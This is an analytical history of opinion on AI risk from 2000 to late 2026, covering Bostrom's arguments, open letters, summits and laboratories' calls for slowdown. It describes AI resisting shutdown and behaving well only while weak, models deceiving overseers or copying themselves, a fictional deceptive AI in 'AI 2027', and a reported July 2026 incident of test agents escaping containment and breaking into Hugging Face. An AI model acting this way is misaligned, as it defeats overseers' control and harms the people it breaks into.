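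The clearest change of mind was Eliezer Yudkowsky's. In 2000 Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, helped to found the Singularity Institute, which at first aimed to bring about superintelligence as quickly as possible. Within a few years he had concluded that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be kind, and the institute turned to making one safe. An argument had persuaded him, at a time when no experiment could have done so. He still believed that the machine would be powerful and might come soon, so in Morris's framework he moved from Hype towards Doom by changing only the valence.

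People who hoped for such machines and people who feared them went to the same meetings. Yudkowsky's institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit in 2006. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman to build general AI, approached Thiel through the summit, and he became an early investor. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number one risk for this century".

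Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, turned these arguments into a book that powerful people read. *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that intelligence and goals are independent, so a brilliant machine could pursue a worthless aim. Almost any aim would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. It would benefit from behaving well while it was weak, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. Bostrom also expressed the speed of an intelligence explosion as the effort put into improvement divided by the difficulty of improving further, which makes the weak point in Good's reasoning explicit.

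The AI researcher François Chollet disputed that point in a 2017 essay. He argued that science already improves its own tools, and that its progress is roughly steady even though the effort put into it grows exponentially. The comparison has some force, but a machine, unlike a human scientist, could be copied thousands of times. Bostrom did not oppose the technology. He had earlier written a "Letter from Utopia" in the voice of a blissful future being, and he feared superintelligence partly because a mistake would forfeit such a good future.

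### Why powerful people began to listen

Most of the arguments in Bostrom's book were several years old, but by 2014 neural networks were working. In the 1980s researchers had found a practical way to train networks with many layers, and by 2012 they had far more data and faster chips. That year a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest. The right label was missing from its top five guesses 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Google hired the three of them, and in January 2014 it bought DeepMind for a reported $500 million or more. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one.

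These results showed that AI was improving quickly but gave little evidence about whether it would be hard to control. Public alarm drew on both the rapid progress and the worry about control. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI could end the human race. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

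Galanos, who interviewed 25 British specialists between 2017 and 2019, blames prominent people without technical training for presenting AI as either a utopia or a nightmare. Many of the specialists said that hype could hurt their research, but admitted to exaggerating a little when they applied for funding. The criticism fits Musk and Hawking, but not Legg or Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, who shared much of Bostrom's concern.

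Some of the people most worried about AI saw their fear as a reason to build it. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he told Musk in an email that stopping its development was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. In December they and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with pledges of $1 billion, though it received far less than that in donations. In 2019 it created a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. In 2021 several people who had left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety, founded Anthropic.

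So a warning about AI drew money and talent into the field and helped to create two more laboratories competing to build it. Their founders could reasonably reply that others would have gone ahead anyway, and that careful people should be at the front. Nobody can test this, because we can't observe how the race would have gone without them.

### Asilomar borrowed

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce catastrophic risks from technology, invited AI researchers, executives and scholars to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. Under the principles, AI should benefit everyone, developers racing each other should not cut corners on safety, and people should plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact. Thousands of people later signed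 them.

In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the 2017 organisers used the reputation of the 1975 meeting to present themselves as responsible scientists, while keeping the public out and leaving industry in control. They also recall a meeting in 2000 at which several of the 1975 organisers discussed whether the model still worked. The participants concluded that it did not, because opinions had become polarised and many scientists had commercial interests. Both objections applied at least as strongly to AI in 2017.

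The comparison with 1975 also makes the later meeting look more effective than it was. The biologists had paused some experiments before they met, and enforceable rules followed. The AI researchers stopped nothing, and the call for a pause came only in 2023. Nobody was responsible for checking whether signatories kept their word.

Other parts of the criticism are weaker. Blue and Hogan say that much of the conference dealt with ways to get around regulation, but one of the session descriptions they quote is about updating laws and treaties to keep pace with AI. The commitment to avoid a race was vague but not empty, because it gave critics a standard to hold the laboratories to, and by 2022 they had plenty of reason to use it.

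### The 47%

The AI fear that reached most people in these years was about jobs. In September 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do 70 occupations. An algorithm then used those judgments and official descriptions of the skills each job requires to estimate the chance of automation for 702 occupations. About 47% of American workers were in occupations with an estimated chance above 70%.

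The paper was about what would be technically possible, "perhaps" in a decade or two, and Frey and Osborne said they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, traces what happened to the paper's 47% figure. By January 2014 a *Huffington Post* headline had turned it into a forecast that 47% of all jobs would be automated by 2034, and the claim spread widely within weeks. Other forecasters tried to go further. Some said that 99% of jobs would vanish, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari imagined a "useless class" by 2050. A survey in which experts expected new jobs to balance the losses got almost no coverage. When Audétat visited a Swiss high school in 2017, a boy told him that what he was learning would be useless and that he would have no place in society.

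The gloomiest version got noticed, which Audétat explains by the competition for attention. By his account, the talk of machines taking every job calmed down "almost overnight" after two events in March 2018. On 18 March, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The same month, newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook data for political campaigns. More cautious estimates finally got a hearing, including one from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that put only 9% of American jobs at high risk.

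New evidence doesn't explain the timing of the shift. The OECD published its 9% figure in 2016, although Audétat dates it to 2018, so the better-known number remained popular for two years after it was contradicted. The Uber crash was relevant, because Frey and Osborne had assumed that cars would soon drive themselves, but Cambridge Analytica had nothing to do with employment. Audétat gives no counts for the fall in coverage, so "overnight" is an impression. The change in mood also didn't show whether the forecast was right. Frey and Osborne's estimate treated creative work as among the hardest to automate, but by the summer of 2022 anyone could get a competent illustration from a program.

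### What the newspapers and the researchers thought

Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft tried to measure such moods in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They started with more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and picked out some 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or related terms. Several paid online workers then rated each paragraph's optimism or pessimism and marked any specific hopes or fears in it.

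Coverage of AI shrank after the 1980s boom and rose sharply from 2009. In every period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones, usually by two or three to one. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI nevertheless rose to more than three times its 1980s level. Worries about jobs and ethics also grew, as did hopes for medicine and education. The study covers one newspaper, and its ratings reflect how readers in the 2010s understood articles from the 1980s. Still, it suggests that hope and fear grew together, rather than the mood flipping from utopia to doom after Bostrom's book.

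Researchers gave a similarly mixed answer. In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, asking about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome and a 5% chance to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Grace's group repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out in November. Only about one in six of the researchers they contacted replied. The median for the extremely bad outcome was still 5%, and 48% of those who answered put it at 10% or more.

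## From extinction warnings to a race for advantage, 2023 to spring 2026

When Grace's group surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022, few people outside the field had used a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and by February it had 100 million users (Bareis, 2026, *Ask Me Anything*). Ministers and newspaper editors could now try the technology themselves. Within a year, the heads of the leading laboratories had warned publicly that AI might cause human extinction, and 28 governments had signed a declaration about catastrophic risk. Fifteen months after the declaration, the American vice president told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

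### The alarm of 2023

In February 2023 Sam Altman called the move to a world with superintelligence perhaps the "most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". The same month Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, published a long conversation in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that it scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in the bottom tenth. The Bing episode showed that a large company could not predict how its own product would behave, and GPT-4 showed that the models were improving fast, but neither came close to showing that a machine could escape human control.

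Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2017 Asilomar meeting, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. OpenAI had written that "at some point" developers might need independent review before training new systems, and the letter replied, "That point is now." It did not oppose AI itself, and ended by promising a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they already had. Elon Musk and Stuart Russell signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks.

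The biologists' letter of 1974 had worked better than the 2023 letter. Paul Berg's committee named two types of experiment to pause, and its members were giving up work that they or their colleagues wanted to do. Few people from the leading laboratories signed the 2023 letter, so its signatories were mostly asking others to stop. They also never defined "more powerful than GPT-4". No company paused. Musk had incorporated his AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared.

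Demis Hassabis refused to sign. He argued that nobody could check whether China had stopped, and that chips would keep improving during a long pause, so many more people would be able to build dangerous systems when it ended. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused because he thought six months was far too short. He wanted governments to shut down large training runs indefinitely and to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban.

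Other researchers objected to the letter's framing. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with some of the recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they called the harms of AI "real and present" and blamed the people and companies that deploy it. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose research the letter also cited, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that AI did not need human-level intelligence to worsen threats such as nuclear war. Max Tegmark, president of the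 Future of Life Institute, answered that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention.

This was an early form of the complaint about criti-hype, and it was partly fair. The letter described existing systems as "human-competitive", and its questions about "nonhuman minds" drew far more attention than its proposals on auditing and liability. But harm from today's systems does not make harm from later ones less likely, and the critics said little about those in their reply.

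Hinton's change of mind is the best documented of the period because he explained it. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes him as saying he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. The new language models, above all GPT-4, persuaded him, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. Sara Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports his reasoning that the models had far fewer connections than a human brain but knew perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person. Many copies of a model could also run at once and immediately share whatever one of them learned, whereas people have to teach each other slowly. Hinton concluded that digital intelligence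 might be better than biological intelligence.

Hinton was responding to new evidence about how well machines could learn, but his fear that they would seek control rested on an older argument, which Bostrom had made in his book. Hinton also thought that stopping development might be rational, but that expecting it to happen was naive because companies and countries were competing.

### One sentence and a summit

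On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it, along with Hinton, Bengio and more than 350 others, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, did not sign, and the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders were missing too. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry who had just asked the Senate for more regulation, was also absent from the first list, according to The Decoder.

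The three laboratory heads had not signed the pause letter, but they could sign the new one-sentence statement without committing to anything. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he had kept it short to unite people who disagreed about the remedies. He also called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. In the introduction to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center said it wanted experts to know how many others shared their worry. Publishing the signatures made that worry respectable. Much of the apparent sudden change of belief in May 2023 was people disclosing beliefs they already held.

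The statement's brevity also hid disagreements. A signatory might have thought extinction likely, or barely possible but worth some effort to prevent. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, then explained he did not expect AI to cause extinction and had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis later said he had wanted an extra sentence about the benefits, and had signed because some people were denying there was any risk.

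Outsiders suspected that the warnings were marketing. The columnist Brian Merchant wrote that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI ...". The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated the remark. It also reported the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz's speculation that AI companies were copying social media firms, which had asked for regulation so that they could influence it. Altman had been making such warnings since 2015, before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent them to sell ChatGPT. They could still have helped to sell it, and people probably repeat a sincere belief more often when it is also profitable.

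Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, and others, including Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind, tried to bridge the divide by signing a statement about both present harms and uncertain future hazards. VentureBeat reported on it in *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. The statement received far less attention than the sentence about extinction.

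Governments responded within months. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, invited ministers and laboratory heads to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration.

Two weeks earlier, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, had made the opposing case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argued that AI could prevent deaths from common causes such as car crashes and pandemics, so slowing it down would cause preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". His list of bad ideas began with "existential risk" and also included sustainability and tech ethics.

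Andreessen expected an "intelligence takeoff" that would raise human abilities to unimagined heights, so he agreed with Hinton and Bengio about how powerful AI would become. He differed from them mainly on what Morris calls valence. He claimed to believe in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse", though he also foresaw nearly free goods and a population of 50 billion. His argument about lives lost to delay works only if AI would save more people than it endangered. That was the point in dispute, and his only support for it was a general confidence that people will always master their machines.

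### How the race displaced the warning

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him soon lost their seats. Many commentators saw this as a defeat for caution, although the board had not cited a dispute over safety.

The six months in the pause letter had also passed without a disaster, as did 2024, when several companies released models as strong as GPT-4. This was evidence against the view that GPT-4 itself was a mortal danger, but few of the signatories had held that view. They feared systems several steps beyond it, and an uneventful year offered little information about those. Still, it was harder to keep officials' attention on a future danger.

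Talk of a race with China partly replaced the warnings of extinction. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that the American government would have to run AI development like the wartime Manhattan Project to stay ahead. He considered superintelligence extremely dangerous and saw that danger as a reason to win the race. In July Altman wrote in the *Washington Post* that the world faced a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. In November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

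Amodei made the hopeful case in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, possibly as early as 2026. He rejected the idea that AI would transform everything in days, because cells take time to grow and clinical trials take years, however clever the scientist. But he guessed that it could do 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten, perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He also proposed that a coalition of democracies should secure the lead by controlling the supply of chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits.

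Amodei explained in the essay why he had mostly talked about risks until then. He thought the market would deliver most of the benefits, while the risks could be influenced, and he did not want AI companies to sound like propagandists. His focus changed, but his estimate of the danger stayed roughly the same. He put the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10 to 25% in an October 2023 interview, and the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% in September 2025.

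On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at reasoning. Anyone could download it. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the price of the chips. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

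DeepSeek's release was evidence that China was close behind and that strong models were getting cheap. Amodei argued that costs had been falling at about this rate for years, and that the release made chip export controls more important. Someone worried about misuse could have concluded that dangerous systems would soon be available to everyone. American politicians mostly concluded that their country had to go faster, as many of them already believed.

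Vice President JD Vance spoke in Paris two weeks later, on 11 February. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, in an extract given by the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which praised the speech. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity". He said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). But he also said that not all safety concerns "go out the window", a line that the Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) included and many other reports left out. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift".

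### What four summits called the problem

The Paris meeting was the third in the series that began at Bletchley, and a fourth followed in New Delhi. Each ended with a text that dozens of governments accepted, so the texts can be compared fairly directly.

| Summit | Problem the governments stressed | What they proposed | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse or loss of control of the most capable models | Shared research on risks, safety testing | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU |
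| Seoul, May 2024 | Severe risks, alongside slow innovation and unequal access | Thresholds for severe risk, help for industry | 10 countries and the EU; 27 and the EU for the ministers' text |
| Paris, February 2025 | Unequal access, concentrated markets, energy use | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, without the US or UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Benefits that fail to reach everyone | Wider access to AI, skills and economic growth | 88 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China |

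*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and lists bias and privacy among its concerns. It then warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It never mentions extinction, so it was already softer than the scientists' one-sentence warning in May.

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three Seoul texts. The leaders made safety one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity, which looks like a retreat, but their ministers described the dangers more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. They named models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They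 also hoped to have proposals for severe risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit. China did not sign the ministers' text.

That promise never became a requirement, because the governments that met in Paris set no thresholds. Their *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Digital Watch, 2025) called AI a "major paradigm shift" and concentrated on access, work and the environment. Business Standard reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Their reasons were nearly opposite. Vance objected to excessive regulation, while a British spokesperson complained that the text had too little on national security and on how global governance would work in practice. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it had neglected the risks.

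Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the 2026 meeting as the first of the series in the Global South and says it brought India a "$200 billion boost". Bhavsar's *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the governments organised their text around seven pillars, including economic growth, science, and secure and trusted systems. The preamble begins with a Sanskrit phrase meaning welfare and happiness for all (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasts this with the emphasis on frontier risks at earlier summits, including Paris, though the Paris statement does not fit that description well.

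Four successive texts shifted their emphasis away from catastrophe, but much of this reflects the choice of host. Britain wanted to lead on safety, France had an AI industry to promote, and India wanted access to computing power and investment. India had also signed at Bletchley, where governments had already called for closing the "digital divide". The declarations are better evidence of what governments were willing to endorse together than of what any of them privately expected.

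### Rival forecasts in 2025

Elite opinion did not simply swing from fear to hope. In 2025, writers published the most detailed story of AI doom yet, the most careful case against both utopian and doomsday predictions, and a bestseller about extinction. There was also a panic about an AI bubble.

*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander and three other forecasters. In its month-by-month story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that codes better than any human by early 2027. OpenBrain uses hundreds of thousands of copies to speed up its own AI research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. A Chinese rival is only months behind, so the company's leaders are afraid to stop when they find signs that their system is deceiving them. In one of the story's two endings, they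 race on, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down and regain control, though a small committee ends up with enormous power.

*AI 2027* has the same structure as Good's intelligence explosion, but it attaches dates and numbers to each step, so readers can check it as time passes. Kokotajlo's median date was about 2028, later than the title suggests, and by the end of 2025 he had moved it to around 2030.

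Twelve days later Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. Electric motors did little for factory output until owners rebuilt their factories around them. A hospital likewise cannot hand diagnosis to a model as soon as it passes a test, because mistakes can do serious harm and rules and habits take years to change. They also doubted that intelligence by itself gives a system much power over the world, and preferred strengthening society's defences to restricting who may build AI.

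The two camps disagreed most about whether AI could get around these limits by doing its own research, since a laboratory can adopt its own tools much faster than a hospital can adopt them. In a joint article in November 2025, members of both camps agreed that AI would probably behave like a normal technology until it could do almost everything people can. They also agreed that a system with such abilities would not be normal if it came soon.

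Investors grew warier of AI in August 2025. Altman had compared GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate in any subject, but when OpenAI released it on 7 August, users posted its spelling mistakes and demanded the old model back. A week later Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, but also called it the most important thing to happen in a very long time. An MIT group reported that 95% of organisations had seen no measurable return from generative AI. The figure came from about 50 interviews, about 150 survey responses and a review of public projects, but like Frey and Osborne's 47%, it was repeated without these details. In September Nvidia said it planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips, and critics said the industry was buying from itself. In October the Bank of England warned of a possible sharp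 market correction.

A bubble means that prices have run ahead of profits, which can happen even when the technology works. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s, but the railways remained. The evidence that AI itself had stalled was weak. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the longest software task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate was about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and two and a quarter hours for GPT-5, in line with the earlier trend, then nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November. GPT-5 disappointed people because OpenAI had led them to expect more.

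On 16 September, with talk of a bubble at its height, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argued that engineers grow modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, without knowing what goals they have produced. In their view, a system trained this way would probably have strange goals that happened to accompany good behaviour in training. A superintelligence with such goals would have a use for the Earth's resources but no need for people, and humanity would not get a second try. They proposed a treaty under which nobody could own more than about eight of the most advanced chips without international monitoring. Many reviewers accepted that today's methods don't give precise control over a system's goals but doubted that this made extinction nearly certain, since partly successful methods might improve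 as the systems did.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, dated 22 September and released a month later, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading laboratories did not. By spring 2026 the statement had about 134,000 signatures, against fewer than 32,000 for the pause letter. Since anyone can sign, these counts are better evidence of public campaigning than of elite opinion. The demand had also changed, from a short pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 to an open-ended ban on something nobody had built.

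### Changed minds and changed speakers

The opinions elites express in public can shift because people change their minds, because they keep their views but talk about different things, or because other people get to speak. All three happened between 2023 and 2026, to different degrees.

Altman changed what he asked of government without ever announcing that the danger had shrunk, unlike Hinton and Bengio, who did change their minds about it in 2023. In May 2023 he told senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and supported licences for the makers of the largest models. In 2024 he promised shared prosperity "to a degree that seems unimaginable today", words that Salvaggio (2025) quotes in *Future Fatigue*. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. By then OpenAI had far more to lose from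 delay, and the senators in charge wanted to hear about beating China.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made a similar shift, talking less about what might go wrong with AI even as she came to expect advanced AI much sooner. In September 2023 she quoted the extinction sentence to the European Parliament. In February 2025 she announced a plan in Paris to raise €200 billion for AI. Three months later, according to Bareis, she said she had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it to do so in 2026.

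Researchers also began to expect advanced AI sooner. Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023. The year's news had moved the median estimate of when machines would outperform people at every task from 2060, in the 2022 survey, to 2047. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%, despite the year's letters warning about AI.

Vance's and Andreessen's views changed little. As a senator in July 2024, Vance had already complained that the heads of large technology companies talked about doomsday to win rules that would protect them from competitors. By February 2025 this opinion was American policy because voters had changed the government, and Sunak had also lost office in Britain. Elections explain the contrast between Bletchley and Paris better than any change of opinion does.

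In May 2023, sixteen women and nonbinary experts, many from the Global South, criticised the media for relying on wealthy white men to explain AI's dangers, in Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023). Bareis later studied 86 *New York Times* articles and the public remarks of 17 prominent figures, all men, and found a closely linked network in which hope and dread fed the same frenzy. He thinks the frenzy peaked with the pause letter. But he chose the figures by tracing which famous people referred to one another, so they were bound to be linked. He also defines hype as implausible from the outset, so his study can describe how the excitement spread but can't show that it was unjustified.

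Salvaggio argues that utopian and dystopian talk both respond to the only vision of the future anyone is offering, Silicon Valley's. His argument fits Altman, Andreessen, Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky, who all expected very powerful machines, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor badly, since they offered a different future and won a large readership for it.

Amodei disliked the change. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that the pendulum had swung from risk to opportunity since 2023, although he thought real danger was now considerably closer. Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. When the interviewer, the columnist Ross Douthat, asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be slipping out of control, Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might carry on.

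## The laboratories ask for limits, summer to December 2026

The heads of the American laboratories began to ask for a slowdown while the usual argument against one was still Vance's worry that China might carry on. Their requests grew over six months. In June 2026 Dario Amodei complained that politics was too slow for AI. In September he asked companies to hold back, and on 30 November OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

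### A summer of evidence

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He wrote that models that could barely write a working line of code four years earlier now wrote most of the software at the big AI companies. Anthropic also called that month for a way to pause development that outsiders could verify.

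On 14 July Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test models before release. The industry would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it, much as American stockbrokers fund the authority that polices them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), this was the first time that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all described similar problems and proposed similar solutions in writing. All three did so within five weeks, and in that time the federal government intervened twice to restrict or delay access to new models.

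Other executives instead praised open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, saying they give defenders against cyberattacks more tools. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists their letter of 24 July, which Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign.

That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The damage was small. But the warnings of 2023 had rested on a chatbot's odd conversation and a model's exam results, and this was a case of many agents together doing something their makers had neither asked for nor wanted. It was good evidence that laboratories could temporarily lose control of a system, but weak evidence that AI could cause human extinction, which would also require the system to resist every later attempt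 to stop it.

In August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out a critical cybersecurity risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two, said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

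Later tests suggest that OpenAI was right to worry. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both versions took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though their safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network.

On 5 November the testing non-profit METR published an assessment of the speed of progress, based on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the gain probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that this evidence could help other developers speed up.

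METR's estimate can't have caused the change of mood in September, because nobody outside had seen it. But Amodei had access to the data behind it, so the estimate supports his claim that he was reacting to something he could observe. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) pointed out the awkward side of the same finding, that the company was speeding up while its head wanted a slowdown.

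### Employees speak first

On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the first count of signatures, 1,134. A day later there were 1,224, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. He called the letter the most important in years.

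The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research. They feared that progress would then accelerate beyond anyone's "ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, so that the option would exist when needed, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

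Few people from the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter of 2023. This time the signatories were insiders, including Amodei, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Endorsing it was easy because it committed nobody to a delay. The new letter was also in tension with the one on open models that OpenAI had signed a few days earlier. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it cannot take them back, so anyone can keep developing that model during a slowdown.

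That summer, Altman told reporters in Congress that the employees' petition was "very important", but when someone asked about slowing AI down he answered, "I wouldn't use the word deceleration". He preferred to say that companies needed to "pace" it (Mowshowitz, *AI #179 Part 2*).

The warning that reached the general public came from someone much less senior, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which Coxon had thought was the more careful company. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes Coxon accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all" before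 the end of the decade.

Evan Hubinger, another researcher at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

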